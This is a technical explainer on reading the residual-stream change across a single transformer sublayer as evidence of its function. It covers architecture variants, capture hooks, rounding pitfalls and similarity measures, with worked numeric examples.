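# Using the change across a single feed-forward or attention sublayer as a proxy for that sublayer's function in a language model

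## What changes across one sublayer, and what the change is taken to show

A transformer language model represents each word or word-piece of its text as a vector, a list of numbers. Each vector passes through a long stack of sublayers, each of which adds something to it, and the model predicts the next word from the final vector. Researchers who want to know what one sublayer does often subtract the vector just before it from the vector just after it and study the result, the sublayer difference. This difference is exactly what the sublayer added, but using it to explain the sublayer's function requires further assumptions, which depend on what "function" means.

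### From text to logits

Before the model computes anything, a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. An embedding matrix supplies a starting vector for each token, a few hundred numbers long in small models and far longer in large ones. From then on the vector at each token position is that token's hidden state, and it changes as it moves up the stack. The stack consists of blocks, each with one attention sublayer followed by one feed-forward sublayer. (Many papers call the block a layer and the feed-forward sublayer an MLP, for multi-layer perceptron.)

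An attention sublayer moves information between tokens. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) breaks the computation into three steps. The model first multiplies each token's hidden state by a matrix to get a value vector. It then takes a weighted average of the value vectors of the current and earlier tokens, where each weight depends on how well that token matches the current one. Finally, it multiplies the average by an output matrix. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and the sublayer's output is the sum of their outputs.

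A feed-forward sublayer processes each token separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva et al., 2020) writes it, without bias terms, as FF(x) = f(x·Kᵀ)·V. Each row of the matrix K acts as a template, and the sublayer takes the dot product of the input x with each one. The function f, for instance ReLU, sets the negative products to zero. The output is the sum of the rows of V, weighted by the remaining products. According to the paper, these sublayers hold about two-thirds of a typical model's parameters, which is one reason researchers want to know what they do.

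Each attention or feed-forward sublayer adds its output to the hidden state rather than replacing it, and this running sum is called the residual stream. In a model of 80 blocks, the final hidden state is therefore a sum of 161 vectors: the token's embedding, 80 attention outputs and 80 feed-forward outputs. The model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding, a matrix that yields one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

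### The difference in the pre-norm equations

The Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models that Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied are pre-norm transformers: the model brings a copy of the hidden state to a standard scale before a sublayer operates on it, and leaves the hidden state itself as it was. With h for the hidden state on entering a block, one block computes

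```
a      = Attn(Norm(h))
h_mid  = h + a
m      = FFN(Norm(h_mid))
h_next = h_mid + m
```

In the first line the attention sublayer also draws on the normalised hidden states of earlier tokens. Subtraction now gives the two sublayer differences directly:

```
h_mid  − h     = a
h_next − h_mid = m
```

So the difference across the attention sublayer is exactly its output a, and the difference across the feed-forward sublayer is exactly m. No approximation enters. (Models that normalise elsewhere need different bookkeeping.)

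Suppose a hidden state has only two coordinates and enters the block as (3, 4). If attention outputs (2, −1), the state becomes (5, 3). If the feed-forward sublayer then outputs (−2, 3), the state leaves the block as (3, 6). Subtracting successive states recovers each output, but this requires a recording between the two sublayers. Recordings from only the start and end of the block give the sum of the outputs, (0, 2), which hides the fact that both sublayers changed the first coordinate. The feed-forward sublayer's input also includes attention's output, so a different attention output would in general have produced a different feed-forward output on the same token.

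*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) is a recent example of this practice. It records the residual stream before attention, after attention and after the feed-forward sublayer at every depth of two models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B. One of its measures is effective rank, roughly the number of directions over which a set of vectors spreads. At the depth the paper calls the bottleneck, effective rank rose by about 5 per cent on average across the attention sublayer and fell by about 7 per cent across the feed-forward sublayer. The two changes had opposite signs for both models on all three datasets. The paper describes this result as attention expansion and MLP compression. It measured how the hidden states changed on 240 test items, but these phrases sound like descriptions of each sublayer's function.

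### Three things called a sublayer's function

In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write that their field aims to describe the function of different network components. The word "function" is used for at least three things, and the change across a sublayer is only one of them.

In the narrowest sense, a sublayer's function is its output on one input, meaning the vector it produces at a particular token in a particular sentence. In a pre-norm model, the change across the sublayer equals that vector, so no inference is needed.

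In a wider, mathematical sense, a sublayer's function is the mapping from every possible input to its output. Suppose a model has no normalisation and its hidden state is a single number, and that two candidates for a sublayer are f(x) = 2x and g(x) = x + 1. When the state is 1, both output 2, which is added to the state to give 3. A recording of the change at x = 1 is therefore not enough to determine whether the sublayer is f or g. A second recording at x = 5 would separate them, because f outputs 10 and g outputs 6, but it would not separate f from 2x + (x − 1)(x − 5), which matches f at those two points and nowhere else. Real sublayers are non-linear and take vectors with thousands of coordinates, so many mappings fit any sample of differences unless one assumes something about their shape.

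A single recording can miss much of what a feed-forward sublayer does. In the 16-layer model that Geva and colleagues examined, each feed-forward sublayer had 4,096 rows in V, and a typical piece of text gave a non-zero weight to between 10 and 50 per cent of them. The remaining rows contributed nothing to the difference on that text, although they are still part of the sublayer's mapping.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, describe the same problem in terms of features, directions in the hidden state that stand for some recognisable property of the text. An experiment on one input may show that a feature for Polish surnames, present before a feed-forward sublayer, causes another feature to appear after it. But it does not show whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the Polish-surname feature appears on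 other inputs without the later one. To address this, Dunefsky et al. trained a wide substitute network, a transcoder, to imitate the sublayer, and split each connection between features into a part that depends on the input and a part fixed by the weights. Only the fixed part supports claims about the sublayer in general, and it cannot be found by examining the change on a single input.

The third sense, and the one most people want, is the sublayer's role in the model's behaviour, meaning what the model would get wrong or do differently without it. This role depends on the rest of the model as well as on the sublayer. Two models could contain feed-forward sublayers with identical weights, but only one of the models might use the sublayer's output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) notes that researchers often infer such roles by intervening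 on a component and observing how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation, which removes or replaces the sublayer's contribution, is an intervention of this kind, but recording the difference across the sublayer is not, because the model runs as it would have anyway.

A component's role can also vary with the inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that, in 270 small models trained to classify strings of parentheses, an ablation's effect on familiar data correlated only weakly with its effect on a different kind of data. So even a direct test of a component's role holds only for the inputs tested, and inferring the role from the change across a sublayer is unlikely to generalize better.

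Proposals for what a full explanation must achieve distinguish the mapping from the role. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) treats an explanation of a network as a second, human-readable program. It requires each part of the program to behave like the corresponding part of the network, and separately requires the network's output to change little when the program's part replaces the network's own. A description could approximately pass the first test but fail the second if its small errors have large effects in later layers.

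Asking what a sublayer's function is presupposes that it has a single function, which Sharkey and colleagues doubt. They cite experiments on single layers which suggest that this unit is too coarse to match a network's natural divisions. Williams and colleagues reply, in effect, that a network need not have one true division and that the useful level depends on the researcher's purpose. On that view, a sublayer is a reasonable unit for deciding which parts of a model to cut out, but a poor one for tracing how the model recalls a particular fact.

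### From the difference to the function: the assumptions

Getting from the vector to either of the wider senses takes some or all of the following.

1. The difference is all the sublayer wrote. Csordás and colleagues use this identity for whole blocks as well, when they define a block's contribution to the residual stream as h_next − h, which equals a + m.
2. The inputs sampled represent the others. Csordás and colleagues computed most of their results on ten problems from GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics questions; to speak of the sublayer in general on such a basis is to suppose that other text would give much the same picture.
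3. Size tracks importance: a sublayer that adds a long vector matters more than one that adds a short vector. *Process then Retrieve* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, divides the length of each sublayer's output by the summed lengths of both outputs in the block and names the result the sublayer's "relative contribution".
4. The final vocabulary is the right language in which to read an intermediate vector. Geva and colleagues, who multiplied vectors from every depth by the output embedding to see which words they favoured, assumed ("naïvely", in their own word) that all layers operate in the same embedding space.
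5. Later sublayers pass the contribution on unaltered, so that what a sublayer added halfway up is still there at the top. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, hold that the additive structure preserves information across depth.
6. Effects through other token positions can be ignored. A difference belongs to one token, and attention sublayers higher up may carry part of it into the hidden states of later tokens, where a reading at the original position does not follow it.

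Few uses of the difference require all the assumptions listed. An engineer who ranks sublayers by the length of the vector they add, in order to delete the weakest, has to assume that size tracks importance but doesn't need a shared vocabulary. A researcher who reads a difference as a set of words relies heavily on the shared vocabulary, but not on any link between size and importance. If the words are supposed to explain the model's answer, the researcher also needs the assumption about later sublayers.

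### Why people use it anyway

Researchers use the change across a sublayer mostly because measuring it takes little compute. One forward pass, a single run of the model over a text, produces every hidden state at every depth for every token, so recording the states before and after each sublayer gives all the differences from that one run. Ablating sublayers one at a time takes a further run for each. A model of 80 blocks has 160 sublayers, so one text needs 160 runs on top of the ordinary one, and ten texts need 1,600 on top of ten. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) gives the general rule for activation patching, a form of ablation that substitutes a value from another input: the number of forward passes grows as n times k for n inputs and k components.

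Some of this computation is avoidable. Khemais (2026), in *Cost Accounting for Reactive Computational Graphs*, points out that standard tools rerun the whole model for each intervention, although nothing below the altered component has changed. Recomputing only what lies above that component saves half the work on average when every layer takes about the same compute, so the 160 runs take about as much compute as 80 full runs. The total still grows with the number of inputs and components.

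Gradients save more computation. Attribution patching uses one backward pass to estimate the effect of altering each component, assuming that the model's output changes linearly with each alteration. This assumption does not hold, and Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, report that the estimates can be far from the measured effects. They spent part of a fixed budget on exact measurements of a small sample of components and used the errors in that sample to correct the remaining estimates. On single texts, this lowered the average error by up to 26 per cent compared with spending the whole budget on checking the largest estimates. Considerable error therefore remains after the correction, but attribution patching at least estimates effects on the model's output, which the length or direction of a sublayer difference does not measure.

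Exact ablation is usually feasible for whole sublayers. An 80-block model has 160 of them, and a laboratory that can run the model once can usually run it 160 times. The computation becomes burdensome with thousands of texts, with single neurons in place of sublayers (Zhang and colleagues worked with models that have tens of thousands of components per layer), or with pairs of sublayers, of which there are 12,720. Taking the difference across a sublayer also avoids two choices that ablation requires, namely what to put in place of the missing contribution and which change in the output to measure. Everyone who does the subtraction properly gets the same vector.

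## Recording the difference correctly

Recording the difference correctly takes four steps: choosing a token position, capturing the hidden state before and after the sublayer, subtracting the earlier state from the later one, and comparing the result with the sublayer's own output. In a pre-norm model, the difference must equal that output. Checking this takes one line of code and can catch recording mistakes, most of which produce a plausible vector and no error message.

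### Capture points

TransformerLens is an open-source library that records a model's internal vectors at named places, called hooks, during a forward pass. Version 3 introduced new hook names and kept the old ones as aliases. For block 5 of a pre-norm model, TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components package* gives these correspondences:

| Vector | Current name | Older name |
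|---|---|---|
| State entering the block, h | `blocks.5.hook_in` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_pre` |
| Attention output, a | `blocks.5.attn.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_attn_out` |
| State between the sublayers, h_mid | `blocks.5.ln2.hook_in` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_mid` |
| Feed-forward output, m | `blocks.5.mlp.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_mlp_out` |
| State leaving the block, h_next | `blocks.5.hook_out` | `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` |

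With GPT-2 loaded as `bridge`, the whole procedure for one feed-forward sublayer is:

```
logits, cache = bridge.run_with_cache(prompt)
before = cache["blocks.5.ln2.hook_in"][0, -1]
after  = cache["blocks.5.hook_out"][0, -1]
output = cache["blocks.5.mlp.hook_out"][0, -1]
error  = (after - before - output).abs().max()
```

The index `[0, -1]` selects the last token of the first prompt. The error should be close to zero. If it isn't, the size of the mismatch is often enough to identify the cause. For example, TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* lists `attn.hook_out` twice, once as the attention output and once as the residual stream after attention. Someone who took it for the residual stream and subtracted h would get a − h instead of a. If attention adds (2, −1) to a state of (3, 4), this mistake gives (−1, −5), which differs from the true output by h.

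The opposite mistake is easy to make with BLOOM models. Their attention and feed-forward modules take the residual stream as a second input and add their result to it internally, so a hook on a module's output records the updated residual stream rather than the sublayer's contribution to it.

NNsight, the library Csordás and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 70B, gives access to the inputs and outputs of a model's modules. Module names vary between models, and a companion library, nnterp, standardizes them. nnterp's *NNsight Utils* documents `get_layer_output`, `get_attention_output` and `get_mlp_output`, where "layer" means a block. The state before block 5 is the output of block 4. In a sequential pre-norm model, adding block 5's attention output to it gives the state between that block's two sublayers.

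Two people can also record different vectors from the same model and text, because some software alters the weights when loading them. The older TransformerLens loader by default centred the weights that write to the residual stream, while TransformerLens 3 keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the old processing. Centring subtracts the average of an output's coordinates from each coordinate, so (2, −1) becomes (1.5, −1.5). If the model's normalization layers already subtract this average, centring leaves its predictions the same but shortens the recorded difference from 2.24 to 2.12 in this example.

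### Where the normalisation sits

The original transformer of 2017 and BERT, a text encoder still in wide use, add the sublayer's output to the state and then normalise the sum. This design is called post-norm:

```
h_next = Norm(h + f(h))
```

Here f is the attention or feed-forward module. For simplicity, this example assumes that Norm only divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, as RMSNorm does before it applies a learned scale. If the state is (1, 1) and f outputs (2, 0), the sum is (3, 1), its root mean square is about 2.24, and the new state is (1.34, 0.45). Subtracting the old state from the new one gives (0.34, −0.55), which makes f appear to lower the second coordinate, although f added nothing to it. Capturing the norm's input, (3, 1), and subtracting the old state from it recovers f's output, (2, 0).

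Large language models have mostly abandoned this arrangement, but several current ones put a norm between the module and the addition. OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, computes

```
h_next = h + Norm(f(h))
```

and Gemma 3, from Google, normalises on both sides of the module:

```
h_next = h + Norm_out(f(Norm_in(h)))
```

The Gemma library's configuration of the 4B model has two switches for the output norms, one for each sublayer, and both are on. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo2 module* describes OLMo 2 as "post-norm" too, so the label alone is not enough to tell whether the norm comes before or after the addition. The name of a model family is not enough either, because the first OLMo normalised before each module, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.olmo module*, whereas OLMo 3 has the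 same components as OLMo 2.

In OLMo 2 and Gemma 3, the subtraction yields the module's normalised output. The sublayer adds this vector to the residual stream, so it is still the right measure of the sublayer's contribution, but it will not match the output recorded by a hook on the module itself. Normalisation also removes the length of the module's output. Before the learned scale, RMSNorm turns both (2, −1) and (20, −10) into (1.26, −0.63).

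This affects comparisons between models. Lombardo and colleagues, who allow for a norm inside the update, compared the lengths of feed-forward and attention updates in Qwen2.5, a pre-norm family, and in OLMo 2. With the output norms included, the ratio of these lengths in OLMo 2 depends on the norms' learned scales and each output's direction, but not on either output's length before normalization.

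Hook names also need to be checked for each model. Llama uses the name `post_attention_layernorm` for the module that normalises the feed-forward input, while OLMo 2 uses it for the module that normalises the attention output. In TransformerLens' version of OLMo 2, `ln2` normalises the feed-forward output, so `ln2.hook_in` captures that output before normalisation. `mlp.hook_in` captures the state between the sublayers, because OLMo 2's feed-forward module takes that state without normalising it first.

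### Parallel blocks

GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere's models, CodeGen and some versions of Falcon run attention and the feed-forward module side by side on the same state:

```
h_next = h + Attn(Norm(h)) + FFN(Norm(h))
```

In a block that runs attention and the feed-forward module in parallel, both modules read the same residual state, though some models give each module its own norm. No state exists between the two sublayers, so TransformerLens provides no `hook_resid_mid` for these blocks. Separating the attention output a from the feed-forward output m therefore requires capturing each module's output. The check is then whether a and m sum to the difference across the block.

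A researcher can still compute h + a after the run and call it the state after attention. The contributions are still correct as vectors. But h + m would be an equally good midpoint, so any measure that depends on the state itself also depends on the order the researcher chose. This affects the "MLP compression" reported in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, because Pythia-2.8B is a parallel model, in which the feed-forward module never receives h + a. For Pythia, at least, "MLP compression" cannot describe what the module does to its input. The result for Qwen2.5-7B, whose sublayers run one after the other, does not have this problem.

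### Mixture-of-experts sublayers

Many large models, DeepSeek-V3 and the larger Qwen 3 models among them, replace the single feed-forward module with a set of smaller ones, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores:

```
m = Σ g_e · E_e(Norm(h_mid)),   summed over the chosen experts e
```

In a mixture-of-experts sublayer, a router chooses experts for each token, and the sublayer adds their weighted outputs. If two chosen experts output (4, 0) and (0, 2), with weights 0.75 and 0.25, the difference across the sublayer is (3, 0.5). This subtraction is exact, but the result describes only those two experts on that token. The router may choose two others at the next token, so the difference recorded there can come from entirely different parameters in the same sublayer. Storing the router's scores with the difference therefore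 helps. These modules often return the output and the scores as a pair, so a script has to extract the output before comparing it with the difference.

Hook names can also be misleading. In TransformerLens, `hook_post` captures the activations of individual neurons in an ordinary feed-forward module, but the output of the whole module in a mixture-of-experts module.

### Several streams, or weighted earlier states

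All the designs so far keep one running sum. Hyper-connections, which researchers at ByteDance proposed in 2024, keep several, H_1 to H_n, and each sublayer both mixes them and adds to them:

```
x      = Σ_j c_j · H_j
H_i'   = Σ_j A_ij · H_j + b_i · f(x)
```

The state "before" the sublayer could mean x, the mixture that f receives, or one stream H_i, or the whole set of streams. Suppose there are two streams, each a single number, 4 and 10, and f outputs 1. If the first stream keeps 0.9 of its own value, takes 0.1 of the other's and receives the output in full, it becomes 3.6 + 1 + 1 = 5.6. Subtracting its original value of 4 gives 1.6, of which 0.6 comes from mixing. To isolate the sublayer's contribution to stream i, one has to capture f's output and multiply it by b_i, the weight with which that stream receives it.

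Google's Gemma 3n uses a related scheme called AltUp, which has four streams, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures.gemma3n module*. For this model, `hook_in` and `hook_out` return the full stack of streams, while `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_resid_post` return only the active one, so the old and new names are no longer interchangeable. A difference between active streams may also include changes from outside the attention and feed-forward modules.

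Attention residuals, introduced by Chen and colleagues in 2026, drop the fixed sum altogether. Javadov (2026), in *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, gives the rule as

```
h_next = Σ_i α_i · h_i,   with Σ_i α_i = 1
```

where the h_i are the states from earlier depths and the model computes the weights α_i afresh for each input. In a cheaper version, the sources are summaries of completed groups of layers plus a running sum for the group in progress. "Before" can then mean the weighted mixture that the sublayer receives or the running sum that its output joins. These can lie far apart. In the 28-layer model that Javadov examined, the running sum had on average only 34 per cent of the weight in the input to attention, and 60 per cent in the input to the feed-forward sublayer, at the final token of correctly answered prompts. (Whether a heavily weighted source matters to the answer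 is a separate question, which needs ablation.) A relative norm or cosine score computed from the running sum would compare the output with a vector that made up only about a third of attention's input.

### Rounding

Even in a plain pre-norm model, rounding can make the subtraction give the wrong result. Most large models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with seven binary digits after the leading one. The gap between neighbouring values therefore grows with their size, from 1/128 between 1 and 2 to 0.5 between 64 and 128.

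Suppose one coordinate of the hidden state is 100 and the sublayer outputs 0.2. The exact sum is 100.2, but the nearest bfloat16 values are 100 and 100.5, so the computer stores 100 and subtraction returns zero. If the output were 0.3, the computer would store 100.5 and subtraction would return 0.5, which is two-thirds too high. Converting the recorded states to a finer format afterwards does not help, because the rounding has already happened. Capturing the sublayer's output directly is better wherever the design allows it, because bfloat16 values near 0.2 are about 0.001 apart and 0.2 is stored almost unchanged.

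If the model keeps its residual stream in bfloat16, though, the rounding also affects the model's own computation. When a sublayer adds 0.2 to a coordinate of 100, later sublayers receive 100, not 100.2, and a hundred such additions would leave the coordinate at 100 instead of 120. The captured output is therefore what the sublayer computed, which can differ from the change in the residual stream that subtraction measures. The two are usually close. The gap matters most when a small output is added to a large coordinate, which happens more often in later layers because the residual stream grows with depth.

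Rounding also sets the tolerance for the check. For coordinates between 64 and 128, bfloat16 rounding alone can produce a mismatch of up to 0.25. Larger mismatches suggest a wrong capture point or an unexpected design.

### Which tokens, and what to average

A recording has one vector per token per prompt, and TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026) warns that tracking the indexes is the biggest source of bugs. The last token is the usual choice for a question about the model's next word, because the model computes that prediction from the last token's final state. It is a poor choice for finding where the model processes a name mid-sentence, since the relevant sublayers may do that at the name's own position. When prompts of different lengths share a batch, the software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones, and index −1 may then select padding instead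 of the prompt's last token.

When using all tokens, it is safer to report the first one separately or leave it out, because it is unusual in two ways. First, it has no earlier tokens to draw on, so its hidden states are the same in every text that begins with it. Many tokenisers put the same start marker in front of every text, which makes each sublayer's difference at the first position constant across prompts. Second, in many models the first token's hidden state becomes extremely large in a few coordinates, and the sublayer that causes this growth has a huge difference there. If nine tokens have differences of length 1 and the first has one of length 1,000, the average length is 100.9, which is far from the length of any of them.

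Averaging the difference over prompts keeps the part that is constant and cancels the part that varies. Suppose a sublayer adds (1, 10) when the subject of a sentence is plural and (1, −10) when it is singular. Over equal numbers of each, the average difference is (1, 0), which doesn't distinguish singular from plural. The constant part may be just a bias term, a fixed vector that some models add to every output. Subtracting the average from each difference leaves the part that varies, here (0, 10) and (0, −10).

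For the same reason, it matters whether lengths are measured before or after averaging. The average vector (1, 0) has length 1, but the average of the individual lengths is about 10. Signed measures can cancel even when computed token by token. Csordás and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between a sublayer's output and the hidden state, which is positive when the two vectors point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other. A sublayer that reinforces the state on half of the tokens and opposes it equally on the rest would score zero, as would one whose output is always at right angles to the state. Lombardo and colleagues averaged the absolute value, which separates those two cases but hides the sign. For the effect of skipping a layer, Csordás and colleagues instead took the maximum over tokens and prompts, reasoning that the model might need some later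 layers only rarely.

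## Measuring the size and direction of the difference

A recorded difference can have thousands of coordinates, so researchers usually reduce it to one or two numbers before comparing sublayers. Four such numbers are common. Here h is the hidden state before the sublayer, d is the difference, and ‖d‖ is the length of d, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The last column gives the values for h = (3, 4, 0) and d = (0, 0, 0.5).

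| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raw norm | ‖d‖ | 0.5 |
| Relative norm, r | ‖d‖ / ‖h‖ | 0.1 |
| Cosine, c | (h · d) / (‖h‖ ‖d‖) | 0 |
| Cosine score | 1 − cos(h, h + d) | about 0.005 |

The cosine c is measured between the state and the difference, and ranges from 1 when they point in the same direction to −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine score instead compares the states before and after the sublayer. For a feed-forward sublayer that follows attention, the state before it is h_mid, so Csordás and colleagues divide the length of the feed-forward output by ‖h_mid‖.

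### How the measures are related

The relative norm and the cosine c together determine the cosine score. By the definitions above, h · d equals rc‖h‖², which gives

```
h · (h + d)  = ‖h‖² + h · d            = ‖h‖² (1 + rc)
‖h + d‖²     = ‖h‖² + 2 h · d + ‖d‖²   = ‖h‖² (1 + 2rc + r²)

cos(before, after) = (1 + rc) / sqrt(1 + 2rc + r²)
```

The last line is the first expression divided by the product of the two states' lengths. If the difference is at right angles to the state, c is 0 and the cosine becomes 1 / sqrt(1 + r²). For small r this is close to 1 − r²/2, so the cosine score is about r²/2. In the example, the sublayer changes the state from (3, 4, 0) to (3, 4, 0.5). The cosine between these two states is 0.995, and the score is 0.005.

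The score depends on the square of r, so it shrinks small changes. A perpendicular difference as long as the state scores 0.29, one a tenth as long scores 0.005, and one a hundredth as long scores 0.00005. A sublayer that adds a vector a tenth as long as the state can therefore look almost inactive.

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song et al., 2025) instead uses the angle between the two states, divided by 180 degrees. This angular distance is 0.03 in the example, and for small changes it is proportional to r rather than r². The two measures rank sublayers in the same order on any single token, but their averages over many tokens can rank them differently because the cosine score gives more weight to a few large turns. The paper describes Qwen3-8B's deep layers as highly similar, partly because nearly half of the model's layers are at an angular distance below 0.2 from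 the layer before. But a distance of 0.2 is 36 degrees, and turning the state that far requires a perpendicular difference 73 per cent as long as the state.

### Changes in length alone

If a sublayer adds (6, 8, 0) to (3, 4, 0), the state becomes (9, 12, 0). The relative norm is 2, but the cosine score is zero because the direction has not changed. Any difference that points the same way as the state scores zero, however long it is. Block Influence, the measure used in *ShortGPT* (2024), also ignores such changes in length, because it is the cosine score of a whole block averaged over tokens. *ShortGPT* treats a low score as a sign that the block is less important, and engineers use such scores to choose which blocks to delete.

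Giving these differences a score of zero is partly justified, because (3, 4, 0) and (9, 12, 0) are identical after normalisation, so the next sublayer in a pre-norm model receives the same input either way. The extra length still affects what later sublayers can do. If one of them adds (0, 0, 0.5) to the longer state, its relative norm is 0.03 instead of 0.1, and its cosine score is 0.0006 instead of 0.005. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) introduces a model that removes the part of every sublayer's output that is parallel to the state, partly because this part lengthens the state without turning it.

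*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) argues that a layer can have a minimal cosine score, meaning that it barely changes the vector's direction, and still influence the output. Cosine treats all directions alike, but the rest of the model may respond strongly to some and hardly at all to others. *Output-Aware Block Influence* (2026) therefore replaces the ordinary inner product with one that weights directions by their effect on the final layer or the logits. If the third coordinate in the example had a weight of 100 and the others a weight of 1, the score would rise from 0.005 to 0.29.

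### Growth of the residual stream

The raw norm of a sublayer's change is a poor basis for comparing sublayers at different depths, because the residual stream they add to usually grows with depth. In *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, StefanHex and TurnTrout (2023) found that the norm of GPT2-XL's residual stream grew by about 4.5 per cent per block between blocks 5 and 41, which compounds to nearly a fivefold increase. The norm grew faster than exponentially in the very small models they tried, but decreased in some EleutherAI models.

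*SiameseNorm* (2026) also reports near-exponential growth of the residual stream in pre-norm models. Sublayer outputs often grow more slowly than the stream. Csordás and colleagues found that this seemed to be the case in Llama 3.1 70B, where the stream grew rapidly, and *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) found a similar gap in models of 16 and 32 layers, where feed-forward outputs grew faster than attention outputs. The last blocks can still add the longest vectors. In the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models that Lombardo and colleagues measured, the length of a block's update rose with depth and then increased by up to ten times over about the last fifth of the blocks. A ranking by raw norm would put those blocks at the top regardless of what they contributed to the prediction.

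Part of the growth is geometric. By the formula above, each addition multiplies the state's length by sqrt(1 + 2rc + r²), so even a perpendicular vector makes the state longer. Figliolia and Millidge point out that only updates that consistently oppose the state would prevent growth. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives a simple case for pre-norm models, in which every block's output has the same variance and the state's variance rises in proportion to the number of blocks, so its length rises with the square root of that number. For example, after 100 perpendicular additions of length 1, the state has length 10. The next addition of length 1 has a relative norm of 0.1 and a cosine score of 0.005. The second addition had the same length but a relative norm of 1 and a cosine score of 0.29, which is about 60 times as high. Sun and colleagues derive a wider range for the growth of the variance,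 from linear to exponential. They assume that states and weights are independent and normally distributed, an assumption that trained models need not satisfy.

Perpendicular additions do not explain the growth of the state in GPT2-XL. They would need a relative norm r of about 0.30 to lengthen the state by 4.5 per cent, and StefanHex and TurnTrout found that the actual outputs were much too short for that. The outputs must therefore point partly along the state. The alignment can be slight, since when r is 0.1, a cosine of 0.05 between the output and the state doubles the increase in squared length that a perpendicular output would produce.

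StefanHex and TurnTrout also tested whether the weights contribute to the growth by feeding identically normalised random vectors into the feed-forward sublayers of GPT2-XL. Between blocks 30 and 43, the outputs grew with depth at the same rate as on real text, although the inputs did not grow, so the weights must account for at least some of the growth. They favour the explanation that a sublayer can write new information at a slightly larger scale more easily than it can cancel old information, because normalisation has removed the length it would have to match to cancel it. The decreasing norms in some EleutherAI models are hard to reconcile with this explanation, and StefanHex and TurnTrout suggest that those models may have learned to predict the missing length.

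Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, may be another reason sublayer outputs don't grow as fast as the residual stream. According to Csordás and colleagues, sublayer outputs have the same expected length at the start of training, and a later sublayer needs larger weights to keep up with the growing stream. Weight decay discourages those larger weights. In *Attention Residuals*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to the residual stream itself, which adds every output with a fixed weight of one and so dilutes each contribution as the sum grows. In Figliolia and Millidge's experiments, standard models reached norms up to 120 times those of the redesigned version.

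Dividing by the length of the state, as the relative norm does, corrects for the growth.

### A few dominant coordinates

The relative norm and both cosines can still depend almost entirely on a few coordinates, such as the very large ones at the first token in many models. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), drawing on earlier work, reports that these "massive activations" are thousands of times the median. They occur in the same few dimensions across inputs, and at delimiters as well as at the start of the text.

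Suppose the state is (3, 4, 0, 1000) and a sublayer adds (−6, −8, 0, 0). This reverses the direction of the first three coordinates, which on their own would give a cosine score of 2, the highest possible. With the fourth coordinate included, the relative norm is 0.01 and the score is 0.00005. A sublayer that removes the large value causes the opposite distortion. Adding (0, 0, 0, −1000) leaves (3, 4, 0, 0) and gives a score of 0.995, although the smaller coordinates have not changed.

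Both situations occur in real models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that a few blocks write the massive activations, which dominate the residual stream until one or a few late blocks write values of similar size and opposite sign. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that, between these blocks, the affected token's state keeps nearly the same length and direction, even across different inputs. Most middle sublayers will therefore have very low cosine scores at such a token.

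A few large coordinates can dominate a measurement of the change, but deleting them first may remove something the model needs. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that one to three "rogue dimensions" often dominated cosine similarity and Euclidean distance in models such as BERT and GPT-2, and that these were not the dimensions that mattered to the models' behaviour. However, *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* reports that setting even the few largest activations to zero makes a model collapse. Both results can be true if the large values act mainly as constants, because a model can need a constant that carries no information about the particular text.

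*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) argues that a coordinate can grow very large without changing the next block's computation much, because pre-norm blocks respond far more to the state's direction than to its scale. This can only be partly right, because growth in one coordinate turns the state towards that coordinate's axis, and normalisation then shrinks all the other coordinates.

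Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardisation, which subtracts each coordinate's average over many texts and divides by its standard deviation. A coordinate with a value near 1,000 on every text then no longer outweighs the others. The states before and after a sublayer should be standardised with the same averages and standard deviations. Otherwise, the difference between them mixes the sublayer's contribution with the change of scale.

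### The sign of the cosine

Csordás and colleagues read a positive cosine c as strengthening a feature already in the state, a zero c as writing a new feature, and a negative c as erasing one. With a state of (3, 4, 0), the differences (0.3, 0.4, 0), (0, 0, 0.5) and (−0.3, −0.4, 0) are clear cases of each, in that order. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average c was near zero in the first layer, mostly positive in the next few, and then largely negative until about the middle of the model, where it turned positive again. They interpret the later switch to positive as a change from erasing information to strengthening it.

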